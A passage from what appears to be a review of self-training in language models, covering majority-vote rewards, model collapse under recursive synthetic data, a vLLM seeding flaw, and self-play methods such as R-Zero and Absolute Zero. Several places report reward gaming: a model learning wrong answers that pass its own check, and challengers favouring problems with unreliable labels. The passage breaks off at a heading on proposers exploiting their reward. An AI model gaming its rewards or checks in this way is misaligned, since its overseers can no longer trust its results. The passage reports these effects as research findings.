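SpeCal closed most of the gap between rewarding majority-vote answers and rewarding true answers, and it took about as long per step as TTRL. It also improved three confidence rewards on Qwen3-8B-Base. But the runs lasted only 500 steps, and in that time plain TTRL gained at least ten points on both models. The comparison therefore shows that SpeCal improves learning while scores are rising, but it doesn't test whether SpeCal prevents the later decline. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement of the activations isn't the same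 as correctness. SpeCal could give extra weight to a wrong answer that the model reaches through several related lines of reasoning.

Checking answers by a separate procedure changes the reward more fundamentally. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an external tool before counting the votes, so outside evidence can overturn a popular wrong answer. He and colleagues instead had the model check its own work on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Checking a solution is much easier than finding one, so the generation-verification gap should be wide.

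The share of correct verdicts dropped around step 200, as the model learned to produce wrong answers that passed its own check, but then recovered and stayed above one half while true accuracy kept rising. By the end of training, self-checking had done much better than a confidence reward. Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved with only one of two checking prompts, while the version further trained as an assistant improved with both, from above 60% to above 80%. The paper classes this as an external reward, but the model still gives the verdict, so the result better supports the view that intrinsic rewards last longer on tasks that are easy to check.

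### A fall with a true reward

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) reports a collapse in training despite a reliable external check, which shows that wrong labels are not the only cause. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote solutions to programming problems, and a grader ran each one and gave it 1 if it worked and 0 if it didn't. The training method was REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO. In a single run of 200 steps, the success rate rose from 25% to 81% within the first 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by the end.

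That run used one random seed, but shorter runs at two model sizes repeated the pattern. Penalties for moving away from a reference model didn't help. In a series of three 50-step runs, each starting where the last one ended, every run peaked at 94% or higher. Without a penalty, the runs ended at 6%, 75% and 22%. With a fixed penalty, they ended at 7%, 10% and 8%, possibly because each new run used the damaged model as its reference.

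Lin attributes the fall to over-optimisation, in which training first strengthens useful habits and then narrows the model to brittle patterns that happened to earn rewards. The experiments don't isolate this cause. The fall could also occur because REINFORCE, as used here, keeps changing the weights even when every answer to a question succeeds. GRPO doesn't do that, yet in a series of 20-step runs the success rate dropped by about 17 points from peak to end with each method. More of the gain carried over from one run to the next with GRPO, however.

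Performance doesn't always fall with a true reward. In experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, models trained on true answers kept improving after the self-rewarded ones had collapsed. A small dataset doesn't always prevent a fall, since Lin's set-up used only 50 training problems per run. The code experiments differ from the maths ones in model, task and training method, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time.

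An external check makes the fall easier to handle. Lin carried forward the best version of the model from each run and limited the next run to three steps beyond the previous peak. After ten runs, the success rate averaged 22%, compared with 12% without the rule. The rule works because test results show the peak as it happens. Under a majority reward, agreement is still rising when accuracy starts to fall, so the training signal doesn't show when to stop.

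## What many rounds of training on own text do

Training on raw samples has no reward that a model can exploit, but repeating it for many rounds loses information. Each round starts from a finite sample of the model's text, and anything the sample misses is absent from the next round's training data.

A token with probability 0.01 is missing from 100 draws 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. If the next model copies the frequencies in its data, it gives the missing token a probability of zero. In other samples the token turns up two or three times, and its probability doubles or triples. These changes cancel out on average, but a token at zero can't come back, so tokens keep dropping out until only one is left. Each token's chance of being the last one equals its original probability.

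With large samples, variety disappears very slowly. We can measure variety as the chance that two draws from the model differ. With M draws per round, this chance is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/M each round, so it halves in about 69 rounds with 100 draws and in about 1,455 rounds with 2,100. Real language models don't copy frequencies exactly. They never give a token a probability of exactly zero, and they can learn about a rare word from similar text, but their training also introduces errors that a larger sample doesn't remove.

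### Replacing the original data or keeping it

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) divides model collapse into two stages. In early collapse, the model loses information about rare events. In late collapse, its outputs converge on a narrow distribution that barely resembles the original one. The paper also proves that if each round fits a normal distribution to a fixed number of samples from the previous round's distribution, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1.

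The researchers also ran the loop on OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from those articles, and trained the next model on the continuations. They measured each model's perplexity on held-out articles. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Training on the real articles lowered OPT's perplexity from 115 to 34, and training on generated text alone then raised it again. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-round model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in every round, performance declined only slightly.

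Sampling error was only part of the cause. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for high-probability sequences instead of drawing tokens at random, so every round also systematically removed unlikely text.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned a different part of the set-up. Old text doesn't disappear from the internet when new text arrives, so they compared replacing the data in each round with adding to it. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model generate a new dataset of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on held-out stories rose over the rounds. When the researchers kept everything, the error stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the benefit came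 from keeping the original data, whether or not a person had written it.)

With replacement, the error rose faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. One would expect this if a low temperature removes rare tokens in addition to those lost by chance.

Their proof uses linear regression, where the error has an exact formula. Let d be the number of inputs, T the number of data points per round and σ² the variance of the noise. A model fitted to the real data has an expected error of σ²d/(T − d − 1). The table gives the error in round n as a multiple of this first error, counting the fit to real data as round 1.

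| Training data in round n | Multiple of the first error | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Newest generated data only, fixed amount | n | 10 |
| Newest generated data only, n times as much | about 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | 2.9 |
| Original data and all generated data | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² | 1.55 |

With accumulation, the data added in round i make up 1/i of the training set, so their noise moves the fit only 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. These terms sum to less than π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds follow. In the middle row, more data slows the growth of the error but doesn't stop it, because the model no longer trains on the original data. Larger generated datasets likewise slowed the language models' decline, but only keeping the original stories prevented it.

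Error can grow even when it stays bounded. In the linear model, accumulating data eventually leaves 64% more error than the first fit, which used only real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) raises this objection, citing work by Kazdan and colleagues in which accumulated synthetic data left the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

Part of the later disagreement is about the word "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it only for an error that grows without limit, and count at least three other meanings in the literature. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes one study in which the error levels off when each round trains on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data, and another in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. Both results can be right if the second study counts a lasting loss of quality as collapse.

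Other work has narrowed the conditions under which real data helps. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), enough human data prevents collapse, but adding a small fixed share in each round does not. Shumailov and colleagues may therefore have got a good result with 10% real data partly because they ran few rounds. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) cites an experiment with logical expressions, which a program can check for correctness. The share of synthetic data was the main predictor of collapse in that experiment. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), accumulation works only under certain mathematical regularity conditions, and biased selection of samples can speed up collapse. Biased selection matters for bootstrapping because a filter introduces it by keeping one style of answer more often than others.

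Most bootstrapping experiments start from a pretrained model, so the original data still influences the weights. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) nevertheless includes repeated fine-tuning of a pretrained model in the same loop, and calls collapse inevitable when the training data is purely synthetic.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, repeated the OPT experiment for ten rounds with groups of 1, 2, 4 or 16 models. In each round, they pooled the text from all the models in a group, shuffled it and divided it equally among them. A single model did best over the first few rounds, but groups of four had the lowest average perplexity over all ten. Sampling with some randomness or adding 10% real data also reduced the damage. Single models collapsed more severely at 350 million parameters than at 125 million.

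They suggest that different models correct each other's errors. Alternatively, each model may have drifted less per round because it had fewer updates. The total amount of text was fixed, so each of 16 models trained on a sixteenth of it. Training a single model on a sixteenth of the data would help to separate the two explanations.

### Plain self-training with larger models

These experiments used very small models, while most reports of successful self-improvement used larger ones and carefully designed prompts or filters. To find out which difference matters, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues ran a deliberately plain loop on OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters (*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, 2026). OLMo-2's pretraining data is public, so they could measure perplexity on the text the models were originally trained on.

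In each of three rounds, the model generated one billion tokens and then continued its pretraining on them. It started each text with no prompt, or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document. The table shows the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading, and perplexity, where lower is better.

| | 7B score | 7B perplexity | 13B score | 13B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
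| Original model | 59.9 | 11.0 | 65.3 | 9.6 |
| Three rounds, no opening text | 58.6 | 11.8 | 63.6 | 10.2 |
| Three rounds, 3-token openings | 58.4 | 12.0 | 63.1 | 10.1 |
| Three rounds, 64-token openings | 59.0 | 12.0 | 63.6 | 10.1 |

The average score fell below the original in every setting and every round. Perplexity was also worse after three rounds in all six cases. The only clear improvement in perplexity was from 9.6 to 9.3, for the 13-billion-parameter model after its first round without opening text. This improvement is doubtful because a separate comparison in the same paper gives 10.5 before and 10.6 after for what appears to be the same test.

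Filtering the generated text by perplexity didn't help either. For one round of training the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers generated three times as much text and kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. Keeping the middle third matched the original score of 59.9, and keeping either of the other thirds gave a slightly lower score. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and predictable text isn't necessarily informative.

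The decline was only one to two points over three rounds. Further training on any text might cause some of it, so the researchers also trained both models on a billion tokens of real text from a later stage of OLMo-2's pretraining. The smaller model rose to 60.6 and the larger one stayed at 65.3, compared with 59.7 and 64.5 after one round on their own text. In a second control, which used text from the original pretraining corpus, the smaller model scored 66.3, higher than the original 13-billion-parameter model. A billion tokens of familiar text shouldn't have such a large effect, so this figure may reflect an error in the set-up.

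Poor text quality seems a more likely cause of the decline than low variety. GPT-4o picked the smaller model's texts over real ones as training material in 10.8% of comparisons in the first round and 1.4% in the third. The researchers found no consistent relation between the variety of the generated texts and how well the models did.

The larger model lost more points in all three settings. That fits Hodel and West's finding about size, but the larger model also trained at a higher learning rate.

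Nakamura and colleagues conclude that plain self-training leads to collapse, and that reported self-improvement probably comes from human-designed procedures that bring in outside intelligence. Their experiment supports the first claim for models of the size they tested, but it doesn't test the second. The second claim seems too strong, because simple self-distillation produces gains without any judgement of the answers.

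### When every prompt gets the same random draws

Some experiments have found repeated phrases within ten rounds, although sampling error alone should reduce variety only slowly in models trained on thousands of texts per round. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, traced one kind of rapid loss of variety to how the software draws random numbers.

The software is vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. For each position in a text, it draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary from an exponential distribution with mean 1. It then divides each token's probability by its draw and picks the token with the highest ratio. For a single text, this method picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it.

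The problem arises when a script sets a random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. If the script sends many prompts with the same seed, vLLM gives each prompt its own random number generator but starts them all in the same state, so every text gets the same draw at a given position. If the next round reuses the seed, it repeats those draws.

In the example below, token C has a very small draw, which gives it an advantage in every text. Each cell shows a token's probability divided by its draw.

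| | Token A (draw 1.2) | Token B (draw 0.9) | Token C (draw 0.1) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0.60/1.2 = 0.50 | 0.30/0.9 = 0.33 | 0.10/0.1 = 1.00 | C |
| Second prompt | 0.70/1.2 = 0.58 | 0.25/0.9 = 0.28 | 0.05/0.1 = 0.50 | A |
| Second prompt, next round | 0.68/1.2 = 0.57 | 0.24/0.9 = 0.27 | 0.08/0.1 = 0.80 | C |

In the first round, C wins only for the first prompt. Training on the resulting text makes C slightly more likely in general, which is enough for C to win for the second prompt too when the next round reuses the same draws. With new draws, C would usually have lost its advantage.

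Liu and Han derive how strong the effect is. Across many prompts, a token with probability p and draw x wins in a share of about

w = exp(−x(1 − p)/p)

of the texts. Averaged over all possible draws, w equals p. But a token with a probability of 0.05 and a draw of 0.05 wins in 39% of the texts, nearly eight times as often as it should.

In this simplified formula, each round of training closes a fraction η of the distance between p and w. With η = 0.5 and the same draw every time, the token's probability rises from 5% to 22%, 53% and 74% in three rounds. If the draw changes each time, the expected change is zero. The formula doesn't predict which models are most vulnerable.

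To test this, Liu and Han ran the loop on eight open base models with 1 to 4 billion parameters:

1. The model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95.
2. A filter removed texts that were very short or repeated themselves, and kept 2,100 of the rest.
3. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those texts and used it for the next round.

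Each round restarted from the original weights, so only the text carried over. Variety is the number of distinct four-word sequences in 800 texts divided by the total number of four-word sequences. The table compares four ways of setting the seed, before training and after three rounds.

| Seed rule | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| One seed for all prompts, reused every round | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
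| One seed for all prompts, new every round | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
| A separate seed for each prompt, reused every round | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| A separate seed for each prompt, new every round | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

The rapid loss occurs only when the prompts share a seed and that seed is reused. If each prompt reuses its own seed, the draws still repeat, but no token gains an advantage in many texts at once. Seven of the eight models fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 with a shared, reused seed but stayed at or above 0.98 with separate seeds. The eighth, SmolLM2-1.7B, hardly changed in either case.

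In StableLM-2-1.6B, for example, the meaningless phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of 800 texts before the model was trained on its own text, then in 16, 577 and finally all 800 as training continued. The bias was already present before this training. At one position, the model wrote the word "in" in 262 of the 800 original texts, when about 5 would be normal. Liu and Han could reproduce 98% of the tokens in a sample of the original texts by recomputing the random draws from the seed.

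Switching to separate seeds after the collapse only partly repairs the damage. The collapsed model's share of distinct sequences recovered to 0.82, but the phrase that had filled every text still appeared in 46% of the new ones. Using a new shared seed in each round is safer than reusing one, but phrases can still spread. By the eighth round, one phrase had spread to 15% of StableLM-3B's texts, and another to 30% of Minitron-4B's.

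At a temperature of 0.7, reusing the shared seed made no difference over six rounds in the two models tested. A lower temperature leaves fewer tokens with a moderate probability, and those are the tokens a small draw can push ahead of the most likely one. Variety still declined slowly, with or without the shared seed. With separate seeds, the variety of StableLM-2-1.6B's output fell from 0.991 to 0.916 in six rounds at 0.7, but was still 0.999 after five rounds at 1.0. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution a little in every round, which would explain the difference.

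Using separate seeds didn't stop the text from getting worse in other ways. In five of the eight models, the text drifted slowly, and after three rounds its perplexity under GPT-2 Large was between a third higher and about twice as high as at the start. The other three models became incoherent. By the third round, 93% of Granite-3.3-2B's texts contained long strings of symbols, and two Qwen models wrote word lists and switched between languages. The count of distinct sequences didn't reveal this because the incoherent texts all differed from one another. Monitoring a loop therefore requires measuring quality as well as variety.

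It isn't clear how many published collapses involved a reused seed. Shumailov and colleagues' experiment almost certainly didn't, since it used beam search, which needs no random draws. But Liu and Han found the pattern in a study of collapse by Kazdan and colleagues, whose script sent 64 identical empty prompts at a time with a single seed. In one of the study's released datasets, three quarters of the 12,531 rows are texts that occur 54 to 60 times each. The duplicates are consistent with the seeding problem, but they don't show how much it affected the study's conclusions.

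Liu and Han ran most of their settings only once, although they repeated the main contrast with a second seed for three models. In any case, a script can easily avoid the problem by giving each prompt its own seed or setting none, since vLLM draws separately for prompts without a seed.

### More correct programs, fewer kinds

It is hard to know which variety in free text is worth keeping. Programs are easier to judge because tests identify the correct ones, and researchers can then count how many different correct programs a model writes. In *SPECTRUM*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted these over five rounds of training on raw samples, which they call looped self-distillation.

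The researchers used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct and MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. In each round, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 291 tasks, at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95. They trained it on all 4,656 programs without testing any of them, and the trained model wrote the programs for the next round. They measured the results on 500 other tasks.

Two correct programs counted as one structure if they had the same syntax tree, which represents a program's structure and ignores formatting. The comparison also ignored the names of local variables where this was safe.

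Pass@k can't detect a loss of variety among correct answers because it depends only on how often the model succeeds. Let a be the share of programs that are correct, and qⱼ the share of correct programs that have structure j. The expected number of different correct structures in k samples is

Cₖ = Σⱼ [1 − (1 − a·qⱼ)^k].

Suppose half of a model's programs are correct, and each correct program has one of two structures. If the two structures are equally common, four samples contain 1.37 distinct correct structures on average. If one structure accounts for 90% of the correct programs, the average falls to 1.09. Pass@4 is 94% in both cases.

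The table gives the results from 64 samples per task after five rounds. SPECTRUM is the remedy that Long and colleagues propose.

| | Original | Plain loop | SPECTRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 (%) | 37.9 | 41.5 | 40.3 |
| pass@16 (%) | 65.7 | 65.6 | 66.2 |
| pass@64 (%) | 72.0 | 70.4 | 72.6 |
| Different correct structures in 64 samples | 12.8 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| Different structures among 4 correct programs | 3.36 | 2.86 | 3.14 |

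The plain loop made single answers more reliable but removed a third of the correct structures. The model also solved slightly fewer tasks when given 64 attempts. The last row compares equal numbers of correct programs, so the change in accuracy doesn't explain the loss of variety.

Both trends continued through all five rounds. With 16 samples per task, pass@1 rose from 37.9% to 38.4%, 39.2%, 39.7%, 40.8% and 41.3%, while the number of correct structures fell from 4.0 to 3.8, 3.6, 3.4, 3.2 and 3.1. The first round brought only about a seventh of the total gain, which does not fit Gwern's prediction that bootstrapping works once.

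Repeated sharpening could explain both trends. Training and decoding temperatures multiply. Ignoring top-p, a model that copied its data perfectly would, after five rounds at 0.8, behave like the original at a temperature of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The real training probably sharpened the model less than that. Long and colleagues decoded every model at 0.8, so they didn't test whether lowering the original model's temperature would have much the same effect.

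They also tried a temperature of 1.5 with a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.8, close to the settings Zhang and colleagues had used with larger Qwen models. The samples stayed more varied, with 3.7 correct structures in 16 samples after five rounds, but pass@1 fell by 1.85 points, from 37.8% to 36.0%. The first round left pass@1 unchanged. The model, tasks and decoding settings all differed from those of Zhang and colleagues, so this isn't a direct replication. Zhang and colleagues had also chosen the decoding temperature after training, and a model trained on such varied samples may need a temperature below 0.8.

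SPECTRUM changes how the model generates its training data, but not how it learns from them. It works on keys and values, the internal vectors through which attention layers pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each round has four steps:

1. Take 50 tasks with known reference solutions and calculate how strongly small changes in the keys and values would affect the model's loss on those solutions.
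2. Give each direction in which these vectors can vary a sensitivity μ, from 0 for no effect to 1 for the strongest.
3. Temporarily multiply the part of each vector that lies along a direction by 1/(1 + (1 − μ)). The most sensitive directions keep their full strength, and the least sensitive keep half.
4. Generate the programs with this modified model, then restore the original weights and train on everything it wrote.

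After the last round, the trained model runs without the modification. It kept 90% of the original number of correct structures in 64 samples, compared with 66% for the plain loop. A control that used the same 50 solutions but deleted the less sensitive half of the directions also kept 66%, so access to the solutions doesn't explain the benefit. It is less clear why weakening those directions preserves variety. Long and colleagues prove that the modification stays within fixed limits, but they have only experimental evidence that it preserves variety.

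The remedy lowers pass@1 by 1.1 points compared with the plain loop. The modified model also generated 9.9% more tokens, and every round needs a new sensitivity calculation. That calculation uses 50 correct solutions, so SPECTRUM isn't pure bootstrapping. The researchers don't report how it compares with fine-tuning the model directly on those solutions.

The researchers ran the training only once for each method. Their error margins come from resampling the test tasks, so they don't measure how much the results would change if the training were repeated. SPECTRUM's advantage at pass@64 is 11 of the 500 tasks, which could be within that variation. The difference in the number of structures is much larger and appeared in every round. But different structures aren't always different algorithms. When the researchers compared only the programs' flow of loops and branches, the difference in variety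 between SPECTRUM and the control was too small to be sure of.

The extra variety also helped little on new kinds of problems. On 200 introductory tasks from another benchmark, APPS, pass@16 fell from 41.5% for the original model to 35.5% after the plain loop and to 34.0% after SPECTRUM.

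## When the model also writes the problems

A model can learn only so much from a fixed set of problems. If it writes its own, it could replace the ones it no longer learns from and make the new ones harder as it improves. These methods, often called self-play, have two roles: a proposer writes problems and a solver answers them.

### R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used no outside problems or answers for training. They made two copies of a base model, a Challenger to propose problems and a Solver to answer them, and repeated three steps:

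1. The Challenger writes competition-style maths problems, and the Solver answers each one ten times. Five steps of GRPO train the Challenger on the reward below, while the Solver's weights stay fixed.
2. The Challenger writes 8,000 more problems. A filter keeps those for which three to seven of the Solver's ten answers match the most common one.
3. Fifteen steps of GRPO train the Solver on these problems, with the majority answer as the label.

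The Challenger's reward is

reward = 1 − 2·|p̂ − ½|,

where p̂ is the share of the ten answers that match the majority. The reward is 1 if five match, 0.6 if seven match and 0 if all ten do. A penalty then subtracts the share of the batch that has similar wording. Without this penalty, the Solver's average on seven maths benchmarks dropped from 49.1 to 45.8.

### Why the reward peaks at one half

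Let p be the chance that the solver answers a problem correctly. A training step shifts the log-odds of a correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), in proportion to the derivative of the expected reward with respect to those log-odds. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is p and the derivative is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.09 at p = 0.1 or 0.9. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(p(1 − p)), which leaves √(p(1 − p)). This curve is flatter, with values of 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.3 at p = 0.1 or 0.9, but it still peaks at p = 0.5.

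Small groups of answers strengthen the effect. R-Zero's Solver trains on five answers per problem, and if all five receive the same reward, the problem doesn't change the weights. This happens 6% of the time when p is 0.5 and 59% of the time when p is 0.9.

Huang and colleagues give a different argument. They state that the distance between the current solver and the ideal one is at least p(1 − p)/(2b²), where b is the strength of the pull towards the old model. This bound is greatest when p is one half. But by the update formula for majority rewards, the distance is log(1 − p + p·e^(1/b)) − p/b, which is close to their expression only when b is large. If b is 0.01, the penalty they used in training, the distance is greatest when p is about 0.01. One half is therefore a sensible target for a single small step, but the argument doesn't show that it is best over a whole run.

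Since the correct answers are unknown, p̂ measures only how much the Solver's answers agree. A problem earns the full reward if half of the answers agree on a wrong number, or if the wording is so unclear that the Solver reads it in two ways. Unanimous answers are the most likely to be right, but they earn the Challenger nothing, so the reward favours problems with unreliable labels.

The table gives the maths average by round for three sizes of Qwen3. The last row gives the share of the largest model's majority labels that Google's Gemini judged correct.

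| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion parameters | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| Correct labels (%), 4 billion | – | 71.0 | 56.2 | 48.8 | 42.2 |

For the largest model, the first round brought more than four fifths of the peak gain, much as Gwern predicted. Training the Challenger mattered, because problems from an untrained one raised the average only to 44.4, according to the *R-Zero* project page. But training the original model on human-labelled maths problems gave an average of 49.0, about the same as three rounds of R-Zero, so the model gained no more from the new problems than from an ordinary dataset.

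Wrong labels don't fully explain the decline. The smallest model peaked after the first round, when 71% of its labels were correct, while the largest kept improving until fewer than half of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect a form of model collapse. Results were worse when one model filled both roles. Its score fell after the first round, and only 33% of its labels were correct by the third round. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge as a third role.

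### Answers from running code

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, obtained the answers by running code. A single model proposes and solves three kinds of task, each built from a program, an input and an output:

- **Deduction:** predict the output from the program and the input.
- **Abduction:** find an input that makes the program produce a given output.
- **Induction:** write the program from a description and some examples of inputs and outputs.

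For deduction and abduction, the model proposes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The system rejects programs that fail, use certain unsafe packages, or give different outputs on two runs. Python also checks the solver's answers. In abduction, any input that produces the right output is correct, and in induction the program must also work on hidden examples. The labels therefore stay accurate as the tasks get harder, whereas R-Zero's become less accurate.

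The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds. This formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver almost never solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. The preference for very hard tasks is weaker when the success rate is measured over a few attempts, because the solver often fails them all and the reward is then 0. If the solver's true success rate is p and it makes n attempts, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 8, this peaks at a success rate of about 0.26. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) includes a similar calculation for its own reward, with a peak near 0.2.

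Absolute Zero raised Qwen2.5-Coder's combined average on code and maths from 35.0 to 40.7 for the model with 3 billion parameters, from 40.2 to 50.4 for the one with 7 billion, and from 40.1 to 53.3 for the one with 14 billion. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 steps, while the larger two kept improving.

Most of the gain was in maths, although the model practised only on code. The 7-billion-parameter model's maths average rose from 23.9 to 39.1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an assistant version of a closely related model, already scored 37.0. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from bringing out ability the model already had.

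In Huang and colleagues' comparison, R-Zero beat Absolute Zero in maths by about three points on Qwen3-4B. But R-Zero practises on maths problems and Absolute Zero on programs, so the gap doesn't show that majority votes are better than running code. *SPICE* (2025), which describes a system that bases its problems on documents, compared rewards for the proposer while keeping the rest of the set-up fixed. Absolute Zero's reward gave an overall score of 40.7, R-Zero's 43.6, and one based on the variance of the solver's results 44.9. In that system, rewarding problems of medium difficulty worked better than favouring the hardest solvable ones.

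### New wording, old problems

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B for five rounds. The model's average maths score peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, almost back to where it began. They attribute the decline to repeated problems. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares problems only within the current batch, so the Challenger can return to old ones in later rounds. The penalty also compares wording, so the Challenger can ask for the same calculation with a new story. The share of new problems that GPT-4o judged equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71% at first to 84% by the end.

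R-Diverse deals with repeated problems by keeping a memory of every problem accepted in earlier rounds. For each new problem, it computes the highest similarity to any stored problem and the average similarity to all of them:

penalty = ½·max(0, highest − 0.5) + ½·max(0, average − 0.25).

A problem with a highest similarity of 0.9 and an average of 0.35 loses 0.25. Penalizing the highest similarity discourages copies of a single old problem, while penalizing the average discourages problems in an area the Challenger has already covered heavily, even if they don't closely match any single old one. Old problems also make up 30% of the Solver's training data, so that it doesn't forget them.

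R-Diverse detects repeated skills by comparing how problems are solved instead of how they are worded. A separate coding model translates each problem into a short Python function that solves it, replacing the objects in the story with plain variables. Another model turns each function into a vector, and R-Diverse compares the vectors. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels get similar vectors because the same equations solve both. Both models come from outside the loop, so R-Diverse's test for new problems depends partly on outside knowledge.

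With these changes, Qwen3-4B reached 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five. On Qwen3-8B, R-Diverse reached 56.5, while R-Zero peaked at 54.7 and fell to 53.1. Removing the memory, including the practice on old problems, lowered Qwen3-4B's score to 49.6, and going back to comparing wording lowered it to 50.5. Either change alone seems to have avoided most of R-Zero's fall.

Five rounds is a short test, however. The Solver trains for only 75 steps, whereas the most stable run with a majority reward on fixed problems took about 1,000 steps to collapse.

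### Learnable information gain

Wang and colleagues, whose information inequality limits what a closed loop can add, ran several of these methods for 15 rounds. Their September 2026 paper, *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, also proposes a way to detect when a loop has stopped producing anything new. It compares each round's problems and answers with those of the round before:

Cₜ = average cost of round t's data − average cost of round t−1's data.

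The researchers score a text by its negative log-probability per token under a small model trained on the problems and answers from round t−1. To estimate this score, they train a fresh copy of Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, for one pass on that data. Text that follows familiar patterns then scores low, and unfamiliar text scores higher. The researchers call Cₜ the learnable information gain.

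If the small model fitted the previous round exactly, the gain would be

Cₜ = KL(pₜ ‖ pₜ₋₁) + H(pₜ) − H(pₜ₋₁),

where pₜ is the distribution of round t's data and H is its entropy. Suppose 80% of one round's problems are algebra and 20% geometry, and the next round splits them evenly. Counting only the topic, the divergence is 0.32 bits and the entropy rises by 0.28, for a gain of 0.60. If the change goes the other way, from an even split to 80/20, the divergence of 0.28 and the fall in entropy cancel, and the gain is zero. The measure therefore responds to widening but not to this kind of narrowing.

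The measure gives high scores to unfamiliar text, which would include gibberish, so despite its name it doesn't test whether the model can learn anything from the new text.

In a bare version of the loop on Qwen3-4B, which checked answers against known ones, the gain reached zero in round 3. Accuracy on MATH peaked at 43.0% in round 4, then fell to 38.3% by round 8 and 28.9% by round 15. Between the peak and the last round, pass@8 fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of distinct correct solution paths among eight samples fell from 2.6 to 1.4. Wang and colleagues attribute this to self-distillation, in which further training on data that contain nothing new makes the model more likely to give the answers it already tends to give.

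Performance also rose and then fell with the other methods. The last column shows the results of stopping training once the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first value for two rounds.

| Method | Best accuracy (round) | Round 15 | Stopped by the gain (round) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare loop | 43.0 (4) | 28.9 | 43.0 (4) |
| Absolute Zero | 48.3 (9) | 41.6 | 47.2 (7) |
| R-Zero | 48.7 (9) | 44.3 | 47.9 (8) |
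| R-Diverse | 49.9 (8) | 45.5 | 48.4 (7) |

R-Diverse had the highest peak but also declined, starting after the five rounds tested in its own paper. R-Zero lasted much longer here than in the other two papers. Wang and colleagues used a different test and a learning rate ten times as high as Huang and colleagues', so the number of rounds a method lasts depends heavily on the set-up. They also used the same answer-checking procedure for every method, so Absolute Zero's decline may not reflect how it behaves when Python checks the answers.

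The gain is useful for deciding when to stop. Across six methods, stopping based on the gain gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% after 15 rounds. Stopping based on accuracy on held-out problems did slightly better, at 47.0%, but it requires known correct answers.

Wang and colleagues also used the gain to select data, giving more weight to unfamiliar problems and answers and none to those more predictable than the previous round's average. The maths average was 50.2 without weighting or early stopping, 51.3 with weighting alone, 52.5 with early stopping alone, and 53.6 with both. Weighting still added about one point when the stopping round was held fixed, so it raised the score, but this comparison doesn't show that it made the improvement last longer.

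When the researchers continued past the stopping point with problems from public maths collections, the model gained another 2.1 points. They used only the questions and had the model supply the answers as before. So new problems could still help after the model's own had become repetitive.

### How proposers exploit their reward

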